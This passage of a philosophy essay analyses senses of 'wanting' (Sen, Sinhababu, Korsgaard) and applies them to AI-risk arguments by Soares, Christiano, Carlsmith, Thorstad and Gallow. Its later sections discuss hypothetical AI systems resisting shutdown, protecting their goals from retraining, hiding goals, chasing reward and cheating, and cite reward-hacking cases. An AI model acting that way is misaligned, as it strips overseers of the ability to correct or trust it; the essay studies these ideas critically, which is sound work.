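The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen claimed that people sometimes act on goals that aren't their own, which looks like a stronger claim. In "Rational Fools" (1977) he distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. You act from sympathy if another person's misery makes you miserable and you help to feel better, and from commitment if you would help whether or not their misery affected you.

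So far, the committed person could have the other person's relief as one of her own goals. But Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, adds that people can follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others. Peter and Schmid (2005), introducing a *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, report that many readers find this nonsensical, because even the most altruistic person can't pursue other people's goals without making them her own. They defend Sen by arguing that some goals are shared and don't reduce to the goals of individuals. This may be true of two friends moving a piano together, but it doesn't help explain the clerk, who has no interest in how the office runs.

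Philip Pettit develops the objection to Sen in *Construing Sen on Commitment*. On the standard view, being an agent consists in acting on one's own goals. Pettit suggests that Sen rejects this view because he mistakenly takes it to imply that people can reason only from standing goals that form an integrated system. Without that assumption, someone who acts from commitment has just formed a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion. The clerk had no standing goal that concerned these invoices, but she formed the goal of filing them when she agreed to do it.

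Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), replies with an example. You are sitting by the window on a plane, enjoying the sun. Your neighbour asks you to pull down the shade so he can see his computer game better. You think the game is a waste of time and would much rather lend him your newspaper, but you pull down the shade. In Sen's view, you are following a norm of good behaviour that you approve of and that restrains the pursuit of your own goals. He denies that your neighbour's goal has become yours, or that you have a general objective of helping people do whatever they like.

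Sen and Pettit can both be right about this passenger. She pulls down the shade on purpose, so in the thin sense she wants it down, and this is the kind of goal Pettit has in mind. Sen is right that she has no final desire for her neighbour to play his game. We can learn more about her goal by asking what she would do if the shade stuck. She would probably tug it again, but she wouldn't hold up her coat for two hours to keep the sun off his screen. So her goal seems to be to do what he asked, or to avoid standing in his way, rather than to make sure he gets to play.

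They may still disagree about whether a restraint is a goal. A rule against using a window seat at other people's expense limits how the passenger pursues her goals, but it usually doesn't require her to bring anything about. Once she has to act to comply with it, as she does here, it seems reasonable to say that she has a goal.

Sen also applied commitment to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two clerks share a job. If both work, each gets 3 units of whatever they value, and if both slack, each gets 1. If only one works, the slacker gets 4 and the worker gets nothing. Each does better by slacking, whatever the other does, but when both slack they do worse than if both had worked. Sen suggested that people in this position may act as if they most wanted both of them to work, although their real preferences haven't changed.

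Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, thinks it is rational to act on these borrowed preferences, because people who do so do better by their own preferences. This is true of the two clerks together, who get 3 each instead of 1. But a clerk who knows that the other will work anyway gives up 4 for 3 by working, so Cudd's point doesn't explain why she should work. In any case, we can say without contradiction that she wants to do her share in the thin sense, since she does it on purpose, and that she would rather slack while her colleague worked.

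Cudd also proposes that some commitments are tacit. Anil, a student, might choose a mango because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland, without having authentic cooking as his aim. Cudd thinks he still acts as an agent, because he is following a norm he has made part of himself. This may correctly describe people who lower their voices in a library without noticing, but it doesn't fit the clerk, who knows she made a promise and files because of it.

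### The desire behind the end

A Humean has a simpler explanation of all these cases, which is that people always adopt an end because of some other desire. On this view, the clerk who is still employed files because she wants to be paid, the clerk who has resigned files because she wants to keep her word, and the player collects tokens because she wants to play.

Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, turns this into two precise claims. The first is that every action requires a desire, and that the only other mental state needed is a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Together they rule out adopting an end by reasoning from beliefs alone. They also conflict with Bratman's view that acting on a plan requires a state that isn't made up of desires and beliefs.

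These claims would be trivial if "desire" meant whatever moves a person, but Sinhababu means something narrower. On his account, someone who desires a thing feels pleasure when she vividly imagines getting it or comes to think it more likely, and displeasure when she imagines missing it or comes to think it less likely. The desire also tends to direct her attention to things she associates with its object. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) argues for the Humean view on the grounds that it best explains how people act, think and feel.

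People exclude some considerations when they take on a role, and an account of action has to explain how. In an example of T. M. Scanlon's, the chair of a university department treats his own convenience as irrelevant when he makes decisions for the department, rather than weighing it and finding that it counts for too little. A Humean might say that the chair has a desire not to let his convenience influence him. Scanlon objects that this would only give the chair two conflicting desires, one for fairness and one for an easy life, and would not explain why he regards the second as irrelevant.

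Sinhababu replies that a strong desire can shape deliberation without having special authority. The chair sees the selfish option as something he would enjoy but knows he can't have, and he feels displeased with himself when he imagines taking it. The clerk's refusal to consider an invitation for Friday afternoon might have the same explanation.

The hardest test for the Humean is a promise that someone keeps even though it means giving up something she wants. Suppose the clerk's sister is giving a birthday dinner in another town, and the last train leaves at five. The clerk has already resigned and been paid, and she badly wants to go. She will miss the train if she finishes the pile, but she stays and finishes it.

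Perhaps the clerk wants people to think her trustworthy. Cudd discusses a similar explanation of promise-keeping, on which a good reputation benefits a person later. We can test this by supposing that the clerk is moving abroad and that nobody will ever find out who filed the invoices. If she would stay even then, concern for her reputation isn't what keeps her there. The Humean can then say that she simply wants to keep her word, and that she wants this more than she wants to go to the dinner. This desire need not be self-interested.

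If the clerk wants to finish the invoices, then on Sinhababu's theory she should feel uneasy when she pictures herself on the train with them still on the desk, and she should feel some relief as the pile shrinks. Many people in her position would. But suppose she feels nothing, however vividly she imagines breaking her promise. Then she doesn't have the desire on Sinhababu's account, and if nothing else is keeping her, his theory predicts that she will leave for the station. If she stayed anyway, she would be a counterexample. A Humean could insist that her desire was too calm for her to notice, but the more freely he uses this reply, the closer he comes to using "desire" in the thin sense, in which no case could count against him.

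Cudd points out that explaining promise-keeping by a desire conflicts with our feeling that an external reason sometimes moves us. That feeling is rather weak evidence, since people often act on standing desires they don't notice. The clerk's uneasiness wouldn't prove the Humean right either, since Nagel could trace both her staying and her uneasiness to her judgement that she owes it to the supervisor to finish.

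But even if the Humean is right about the clerk, the desire he has found is a desire to keep her word. It doesn't follow that having the invoices filed appeals to her, or that she wants it for its own sake. If anything, his account explains why she doesn't need to, since wanting to keep her word is enough to move her to file them. Once the supervisor released her from the promise, she could go to the dinner without filing anything and still keep her word.

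### Choosing what to aim at

Christine Korsgaard rejects the Humean picture because she thinks people choose their ends. In her Locke Lectures, which Sinhababu quotes and criticizes, she distinguishes *acts* from *actions*. Making a false promise is an act, while making one in order to get money is an action, because it includes the aim. According to Korsgaard, we choose the whole action, and so its aim. An animal's instincts determine what it aims at, whereas people can decide which principle to act on. This is part of why she thinks we can hold each other responsible for what we do.

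Sinhababu answers with the story of Bob, who has received a draft notice. Bob fears that dodging the draft would ruin his political career. He would much prefer to serve out of a proud sense of duty, and would choose that aim if he could. But his desire to do his duty is too weak to move him, so he joins up to protect his career. He can try to strengthen the desire by looking at a photograph of the Iwo Jima memorial on his way into the recruiting station. If this works, he has changed his motives by choosing to look at a photograph, but he still hasn't chosen the aim of what he was doing at the time.

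Sinhababu adds that he has often wished for a stronger desire to work, but has had to rely on similar tricks, such as putting a picture of his dissertation supervisor on his computer desktop. He thinks that if people could choose their motives, he would have given himself that desire by now.

Vogelmann defends a more limited power, that of choosing which of one's existing motives to act on. Someone may decide to help a friend purely for the friend's sake, even though she knows that helping will also serve another goal she cares about. John Searle similarly thought that a voter with several reasons to support a candidate can select the one he acts on. Bob's case is less relevant to these people because they already have the motives they choose among, while he lacks a strong enough desire to do his duty.

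However, it is hard to establish that they make such a choice. Either motive alone might have been enough for the woman to help her friend, and she may be wrong about which one moved her, like the man in Davidson's example who wants to poison Charles for two reasons. We would learn more if helping could no longer serve both of her goals, for instance if her friend asked her to keep her help secret from the person she hoped to impress.

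Bagnoli (2018) argues in *Reflective Efficacy* that Sinhababu misunderstands the Kantian view of reflective agency, and that Sinhababu's own theory can't account for the authority people have over what they do. For a Kantian, choosing an end may mean committing oneself to it rather than calling up a desire. If so, Bob's failure to call up a desire is less damaging to Korsgaard's view than it looks.

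Whether Bob can take on an end without wanting it depends on what counts as taking on an end. He can't make army life appeal to him or give himself a final desire to serve just by deciding to. But he can decide this evening to report at eight on Monday, set his alarm and cancel his other plans. He has then adopted an end in Bratman's sense. Sinhababu can accept this, since Bob reasons from a desire to protect his career.

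Nguyen's players acquire an eager interest in green tokens on purpose and within minutes, so they may seem to do what Bob could not. They do it by sitting down with rivals and a scoring system, which may affect them much as Bob hoped the photograph would affect him. They also already wanted to play. The game is therefore not a counterexample to Sinhababu's claim that new desires come from old ones, though Bob's failure doesn't show that the claim is true. To refute the claim, Korsgaard would need an example of someone who reasoned her way to a new end without starting from any desire.

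### Four changes at the cabinet

We can find out whether someone's end is adopted or final without settling that dispute. The clerk from the opening example files invoices only because her supervisor asked her to and she is paid to do as he asks. Vera files the same kind of invoices because she wants the archive to be complete for its own sake, and Hal files them because he loves filing. We can ask how each would respond to four changes.

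| What changes | The clerk | Vera | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor says the invoices no longer need filing | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| The pay stops | Stops | Carries on if she can afford to | Carries on if he can afford to |
| A machine arrives that files invoices in minutes | Uses it | Uses it | Files by hand |
| A colleague offers to finish the job | Accepts, if the supervisor doesn't mind | Accepts, and checks later that it's done | Refuses |

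The machine and the colleague's offer don't distinguish the clerk from Vera, since both are trying to get the invoices filed and neither minds how it happens. They show only that Hal cares about doing the filing himself. To distinguish the clerk from Vera, we have to take away the clerk's reason for filing while leaving the invoices on the desk. A person who has adopted an end is typically flexible and persistent for as long as her reason lasts, and she drops the end when the reason goes. Someone with a final desire is just as flexible but carries on without the request or the pay.

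The supervisor should cancel the request by saying only that he no longer needs the invoices filed. If he forbids anyone to touch them, Vera may stop too, because she is afraid of losing her job.

Stopping the pay is a good test only if pay was the reason for the work. The clerk who has resigned still files without pay, but this doesn't make her like Vera. She files because she promised to, so to test her the supervisor would have to release her from that promise.

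The other two changes can also mislead us if we are wrong about what the end is. If the supervisor pays by the hour and has no other work to offer, the clerk may ignore the machine so that the job lasts longer. She would then look like Hal, although she has no love of filing. If she had promised to file the invoices *herself*, she would have to turn down her colleague's offer, however much she wanted to go home.

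Another difficulty, suggested by Bratman's account, is that people don't constantly reconsider what they have settled on. The clerk might go on filing for ten minutes after the supervisor has cancelled the request. She may be finishing the handful she has picked up, or she may not have taken in what he said. If she laughs and puts on her coat when someone asks why she is still there, she was carrying on out of inertia. If she instead thinks it over, agrees that the request no longer stands and that nobody will pay her, and returns to the cabinet, that is much better evidence of a final desire. It isn't conclusive, since she may have a reason nobody has thought of, such as wanting to avoid an argument waiting for her at home.

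A person's answers can also change over time. Someone who takes up kickboxing for her health may come to love it, and might then keep it up even if her doctor told her it was doing her no good. Similarly, the clerk would have gone home in her first week as soon as the supervisor cancelled the request, but after ten years of filing she might stay until she had filed the last invoice anyway.

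## What "wanting" means in arguments about dangerous AI

The clerk will stop filing if her supervisor tells her he no longer needs the invoices filed. This wouldn't stop Vera, who wants the archive complete for its own sake. People who disagree about whether advanced AI will be dangerous often disagree about whether capable AI systems will be more like the clerk or Vera. The word "want" fits both women, so this disagreement is easy to miss.

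### Soares and Christiano on long tasks

In 2023 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about AI, started an argument about this with a short post called *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. People had been saying that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, didn't seem to want much, and asking when those who had predicted AI agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the AI systems of the time also did badly at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

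Soares defined wanting by outward behavior. If an AI brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, it wants that outcome "in the behaviorist sense", whatever goes on inside it. In an example he borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking as though it had goals. By this definition, a chess program already wants checkmate to some degree, since it gets there however its opponent moves.

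*Behaviourist wanting* resembles the thin sense of desire, because neither specifies what kind of state produces the behaviour. The two differ when someone takes one deliberate step towards a result and gives up at the first difficulty. That person desires the result in the thin sense but doesn't want it in Soares's sense.

Soares argues that long tasks in the real world are full of surprises. A system that switched to a new target at every surprise would rarely reach its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep coming back to its target. He considers this almost tautological. He thinks it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to get good at long tasks without showing more of this behaviour.

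He also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that an AI's target need not be the one its developers trained it on or its users asked for. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, though an observer might have thought they were trying to pass on as many of their genes as possible. When their descendants invented birth control, it became clear that passing on genes had never been the target. Soares expected AI systems to end up with a similar mix of goals that only correlated with the intended one in training. If people then tried to shut such a system down, it would treat them as another obstacle.

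Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, objected in the comments that language models already fitted the definition. A model asked how to get X gives a plan for doing so, and changes the plan when something gets in the way. But the same model gives equally good help with Y if asked for that instead, so people can control what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do this.

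Christiano thought Soares's case combined two claims. One is that an AI which carries out a long task by definition wanted to do it. The other is that an AI which wants something will undermine the measures people take to keep it safe. He called this a sleight of hand because "want" changes meaning between the two claims.

A commenter sympathetic to Soares replied that an AI still wants things even if people can control what it wants. The commenter agreed that an AI would be very safe if it wanted whatever its prompt specified, but said the post claimed only that wanting goes with success at long tasks. Whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want is a separate question.

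Another commenter compared the AI agents of 2023 to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. People had written the prompts and surrounding software that kept the agent on course, and they could read its intermediate goals in its written reasoning. So the overall system could pursue a distant result even if the model inside it planned only the next step. But the commenter conceded that this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, in which developers repeatedly reward a system for succeeding, rather than from imitating people or from human-designed software.

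Soares's defenders are right about his definition of "want", since he stated it and language models can meet it. But his post does more than report a correlation. He also wrote that an AI would treat people who try to shut it down as an obstacle, which requires the AI to have a goal that survives a change of instructions. Wanting in the behaviourist sense doesn't guarantee such a goal, and he connects the two only through a further claim that he argues for lightly.

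Since that exchange, AI agents have become much better at long tasks. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks require working around many obstacles, so today's agents want things in Soares's sense far more than the systems he was writing about did. This doesn't settle the argument with Christiano, who already saw AI systems improving at long tasks in 2023 and asked Soares to name a task they couldn't do without wanting things. We still need to find out what an agent does when someone gives it a different job, however long it works.

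Steven Byrnes reviewed Soares's post in 2024 and thought its main insight was that investors regret that AI systems don't try hard to achieve distant goals on their own, while people worried about safety describe the same fact with relief. If investors get the systems they are paying for, that reason for relief will be gone. But Byrnes voted against including the post in a collection of the year's best, partly because it didn't discuss the reasons for hope.

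### The risk argument in numbered steps

Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument for AI risk, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticizes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has six premises: (1) it will become possible to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use; (4) some agents with wrong goals will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has no power left; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. The word "want" doesn't appear in these premises, although an agent that seeks power over people must want something in some sense. The following version shows where the word matters, with the sense each step needs in brackets.

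(R1) AI systems that succeed at long, hard tasks want some outcome. (Behaviourist wanting.)

(R2) Many of them will want something that people didn't intend, so people will try to redirect them or switch them off. (Either a badly specified adopted end or a persistent goal.)

(R3) A system that wants an outcome will try to overcome whatever stands in its way, including people who try to redirect it or switch it off. (A persistent goal, in most cases.)

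(R4) Some of the systems in (R2) will be able to overcome those people. (No sense of "want", since this is about ability.)

(R5) So people will lose control of some AI systems.

The argument is valid if "want" keeps one meaning throughout. Suppose it means having a *persistent goal*, one that a system keeps pursuing across contexts and after someone has changed or withdrawn the instruction that set it. Then (R3) is plausible, but (R1) becomes a prediction that training for long tasks will produce such goals, and it needs evidence. If "want" has its behaviourist sense instead, (R1) is nearly true by definition, but (R3) is false of any system that switches tasks when told to. Anyone who accepts (R1) in the behaviourist sense and (R3) in the persistent-goal sense is equivocating.

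Soares's definition mentions a wide variety of obstacles, not every obstacle, so a system could meet it without resisting being switched off. This means (R3) can't be defended just by saying that being switched off is another obstacle, which a system that overcomes obstacles will also overcome. A chess program can beat almost any sequence of moves but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. An agent that is good at working around software bugs might also not resist when its user tells it to stop, because the instruction changes what it is trying to do.

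*Retargeting*, which means changing what a system pursues by giving it a new instruction, also gives people less control than it first appears to. Suppose the clerk sees her supervisor crossing the office to tell her to stop filing. If she aims to do what he wants, she waits for him to speak. If she aims only to get the invoices filed, as she was told to, she has a reason to slip out with them before he reaches her. Perhaps she would stop at once in either case if he managed to tell her. So a system could drop its goal whenever a new instruction arrived and still try to prevent the instruction from arriving. This is why (R3) needs a persistent goal in most cases but not all.

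In his review, Byrnes described three ways the danger might not follow. An AI that wants to finish a long task may also want to act with integrity, and it may act on the second want when the two conflict, as people sometimes do. Developers may design what the AI wants so that turning against its users never looks like a good way to get it, though Byrnes was unsure how practical this is. Or people may choose not to build systems that pursue long tasks on their own, for instance by keeping a person involved at each stage. The growth of AI agents has made this third possibility much less likely. The other two remain open, and either would make (R3) false for some systems that want things in Soares's sense.

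To support (R2), people often appeal to philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* reconstructs the case for existential risk from two premises, this thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control. Together, the premises imply that such an AI *might* have a goal at odds with human existence. To show that it probably would, we need to know something about how AI systems get their goals.

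Some evidence suggests that training can instil the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to pursue the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then deforested places where they were scarce. He doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from such cases, because the agents were very simple, and a system trained on a vast range of text is less likely to confuse keys with chests. He also points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned without being dangerous. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that values some other goal enough to outweigh this harm.

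Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused to consider this and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model understands what people asking for a cure would object to. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, since people can also explain why a shortcut is wrong and then take it.

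Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have alien motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies that this may not matter much. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use, and an AI with alien motives might also behave reliably enough. But if AI systems are smarter than people and have alien motives, the essay calls it extremely dangerous to depend on them to turn down opportunities for power.

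### Five claims about what AI systems will do

"Seeking power" and "escaping control" cover several kinds of behaviour that require different things of a system.

| Claim about an AI system | Must it pursue an outcome despite obstacles? | Must the goal survive a new instruction? | Must it care about outcomes beyond the task? | Must anything attract it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will seek resources or avoid shutdown as a means | Yes | No | No | No |
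| It will protect its goal from change | Yes | Usually, unless it acts before the instruction arrives | Yes, if the change would come after the task is done | No |
| It will hide a goal of its own | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| It will seek reward in whatever it does | Yes | Yes | Yes, about reward, though perhaps only for the task at hand | No |
| It will keep to the task people give it | Yes, if the task is hard | No, and it had better not | Yes, if it is to avoid harmful means | No |

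### Resources and survival as means to an assigned end

Russell's best-known example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it stops working, so it has a reason to stay in working order. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the example to argue that self-preservation can be rational even for an agent with the most trivial task. The paper also describes agents that OpenAI trained to play hide and seek, which learned to use the objects around them as tools because this helped them hide or find one another.

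The robot doesn't need to love coffee or care whether anyone drinks it tomorrow. An adopted end is enough, as it is for harmful means in general. Suppose the clerk's supervisor tells her only that every invoice must be in the archive by five. The cabinet is locked, so she forces it. One invoice is missing, so she forges a copy. She has no final desire to have the invoices filed, and she would have stopped if he had told her to, but he didn't find out until six, after she had done both. The speed of AI agents makes this worse, since they can do a great deal before anyone thinks to give them a new instruction.

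Most clerks wouldn't do this, because they care about things besides the task, including respecting locks and being honest. They also understand that the supervisor wouldn't want them to do whatever it takes to complete the archive. So if an adopted end leads to harm, either the system has misunderstood the end or it cares too little about everything else.

How a robot treats shutdown depends on exactly what its goal is. A robot whose goal is to have the coffee fetched has a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off. If its goal is to do what its user asks, it still has a reason to avoid falling down the stairs, but none to resist when the user asks it to shut down.

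Russell's point is an instance of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom's claim that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. He listed preserving itself, keeping its goals, improving its own mind, developing technology and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests that many or all of these count as pursuing power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says that stories in which AI gets rid of humanity commonly assume this thesis, and cites Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book as an example.

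In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that such arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If a colleague will bring the coffee whenever the robot breaks down, the robot's survival promotes the goal of the *robot's* fetching the coffee, but it doesn't obviously promote the goal of having coffee on the desk. Like Vera and Hal, two robots could do the same work with different ends, and only one would have much reason to survive.

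Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from the claim that certain things would be useful for a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad thinks the second claim is much harder to establish than the first. Even the second isn't enough for the argument for existential risk, because it leaves open how much power agents will pursue. The argument needs the stronger claim that many agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, Thorstad writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise note that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals, and that AI systems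 may desire power without desiring it strongly enough to seek human extinction.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose final desires we know nothing about. A function D gives each way the world could turn out, W, a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies her. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

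EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability of W if she performs A, and the sum is over all possible outcomes. Since we don't know D, Gallow treats its values as random. Every outcome has the same expected value, with values above and below it equally likely, and we can't infer anything about how much Sia likes one outcome from how much she likes another.

On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. If she has to choose between resisting shutdown and allowing it, we should expect her to resist half the time. This gives no support to the thesis that instrumental reasons favour survival.

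When Sia has three or more options, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the values of D follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for each outcome. The standard deviation of EU(A) is then σ multiplied by √(Σ P_A(W)²). An act that is certain to lead to one outcome has a standard deviation of σ. An act that could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability has a standard deviation of σ × √(4 × 1/16), or half of σ, because outcomes Sia likes and outcomes she dislikes tend to cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either very good or very bad by her standards. Since she picks the best act available, its greater chance of being very good makes her more likely to choose it. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or improving her mind would leave less to chance, and a better mind might even make it harder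 for Sia to predict what she would do.

Gallow finds another bias when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose someone offers her one of ten prizes each day, and she can take it or wait, but the game ends when she takes one. If every prize has the same chance of being her favourite, she will take the first only one time in ten. So she tends to choose acts that lead to more choices later. This differs from a bias towards survival. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so other things being equal she is more likely to play.

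Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. In his example, Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the delivery.

An agent with an even chance of resisting shutdown would still be alarming, whether or not we called that a bias. Gallow also proves that when Sia has three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being the one she picks, which is worrying if one of them would be disastrous. That minimum falls quickly as the number of options grows, though, to about 0.2% with ten.

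Gallow's assumption that how much Sia likes one outcome is unrelated to how much she likes another is also doubtful. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one. If Sia likes similar outcomes about equally, extra resources may help her far more often than they would if her desires were unrelated. Developers also don't pick an AI's goals at random. Gallow grants that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to desire that task than anything else, and that an intelligent system may have no desires at all, but he sets both points aside.

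*The Veto Variable*, a 2026 reply, treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI system whatever its goal. In support, it cites the biases Gallow found towards having more choices and towards keeping one's desires, but it acknowledges that he found none towards survival. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, another 2026 reply, objects to the picture of an agent as a single optimizer whose one overriding goal determines everything else it pursues. It argues that a truly intelligent agent would be flexible and opportunistic, and that having many values helps it cope with an unpredictable world. This weakens the inference from "power would be useful" to "it will seize power", but it doesn't show that human welfare would be among those values.

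### Protecting a goal from change

Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals, and Gallow partly agrees. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change her desires so that she will choose a. There are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of the first two she likes better. So if each of the three results is equally likely to be her favourite, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three. Gallow thinks the same should hold for many other decisions, though not all, since changing a goal is sometimes the best way to achieve it.

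Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But in their view, an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it currently has. While it has the goal, it hasn't yet abandoned it, and once it abandons the goal, it no longer has to take the means to it, so giving up the goal is never instrumentally irrational.

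This seems right about someone who just stops caring. If Vera wakes up with no interest in the archive, she makes no mistake by staying at home. The argument is less convincing when an agent can see the change coming. Suppose a hypnotist offers Vera a session tonight that would end her interest in the archive before it is finished. When she decides, she still wants the archive complete, and she can see that the session would make this less likely. If she has no other reason to accept, accepting looks like a failure to take the means to a goal she still has. Gallow's Sia is in the same position, because Sia uses her present desires to decide whether to keep them.

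An agent that judges every later moment by the goals it has now has a reason to protect those goals, but an agent that judges each moment by whatever goals it will have then does not. In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan found it plausible that people will build the first kind of agent, since humans are roughly like that. The paper argues only that if AI systems protect their goals, this will be because of the kind of agent people have built, not because rationality requires it of every agent. Southan added that an agent that believed some result to be wrong might have a reason not to let itself acquire the goal of bringing it about, but that the convergence thesis can't assume agents have moral beliefs.

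A clerk who files because her supervisor asked her to has no reason to stop him from changing that goal. Similarly, if an AI's deepest goal is to do what its users ask, a bias towards keeping its final desires would lead it to keep that goal and let the users change its other goals. It might then resist being retrained to ignore its users, which could be welcome or unwelcome depending on who was retraining it.

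### Hiding a goal and seeking reward

An AI can conceal something without having any goal of its own. If a shop instructs its AI assistant not to reveal next week's prices, the assistant may deflect customers' questions because keeping quiet is part of its task. The shop can stop the concealment by telling the assistant that it may share the prices.

In setting out the worry about hidden goals, Thorstad says that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by announcing its plans. To have a reason to hide, such a system must have a goal that nobody gave it, expect people to remove that goal if they found it, and care about what happens later, once it can act more freely. It must also keep pursuing the goal while doing unrelated tasks. A system can want an assigned outcome in the behaviourist sense without meeting any of these conditions. The claim that an AI has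 hidden goals therefore requires the most of the five, and it is also the hardest to check by watching what a system does on any one task.

In the 2023 exchange, Christiano predicted that a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of settings would be particularly likely to want reward in the behaviourist sense, or to want something that regularly accompanies reward. He thought this was much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim about long tasks, and he expected the tendency to grow as systems became more competent.

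A desire for reward persists when an AI's task changes, unlike a desire for an assigned outcome. A student who cares only about marks might write an essay on Hume in the morning and solve equations in the afternoon. Her teachers can easily move her from one subject to the other, and she seems obedient. But in both subjects she will cheat if she is sure that cheating will raise her mark. Similarly, an AI might accept every new instruction while pursuing reward throughout, so its users could infer little about what it wants from how easily they can change its task.

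Examples of AI systems exploiting badly chosen rewards don't establish that the systems want reward. In one example Thorstad mentions, developers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The agent may have been pursuing reward, or training may simply have strengthened the habit of putting on the bucket, like the habit that takes Max to the cabinet at two. To tell which, we would need to run an experiment where we change the source of the reward and watch what the agent does.

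### Keeping to the task

The most reassuring of the five claims is that an AI system will just do what people ask. For this to be true of a hard task, the system must want to complete it in the behaviourist sense, since it would fail if it gave up at the first obstacle. It must also drop the goal when people withdraw it, and must not prevent them from withdrawing it.

Gallow's milk example suggests that such an agent is not safest when it cares only about its task. If Sia wants only to deliver the milk quickly, she has no use for world domination, but she also has no reason to slow down for pedestrians. A human driver avoids running people over because he cares about them, or at least about the law, and he still cares when his delivery route changes. So to do its task safely, an agent needs something quite like a persistent goal, in the form of limits that hold whatever its users ask for.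 Sen's passenger has limits of this kind, since she restrains her own goals so as not to enjoy the window seat at other people's expense. These limits are less worrying than a persistent goal of filling the world with paperclips, because in most situations an agent can respect them by leaving things alone.

None of the five claims requires that an AI system find anything appealing, but whether it does may matter for its welfare. If Heathwood is right that only what genuinely attracts us bears on how well our lives go, an AI could pursue a goal for years, against determined opposition, and be no better off for achieving it. Cappelen and colleagues cite Cappelen and Dever's view that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, are full-blown agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Even if that is true, these systems might have no welfare on Heathwood's view,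 since they could have desires in the behavioural sense alone. Conversely, an AI might find some things appealing and others repellent but drop any task when asked, and people would then owe it some consideration although they had little to fear from it. On theories of welfare that count the satisfaction of any desire as good for the one who has it, behavioural desires might be enough, so we can't settle what we owe AI systems just by finding out whether they are dangerous.

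## How to test whether an AI system has a goal of its own

In the thin sense of "desire", anyone who pursues an end desires it by definition. Similarly, decision theory lets us describe anything a system does as maximizing some *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each way things could go. If this were enough to have a goal, a robot that twitched at random would have one.

### A utility function for every history

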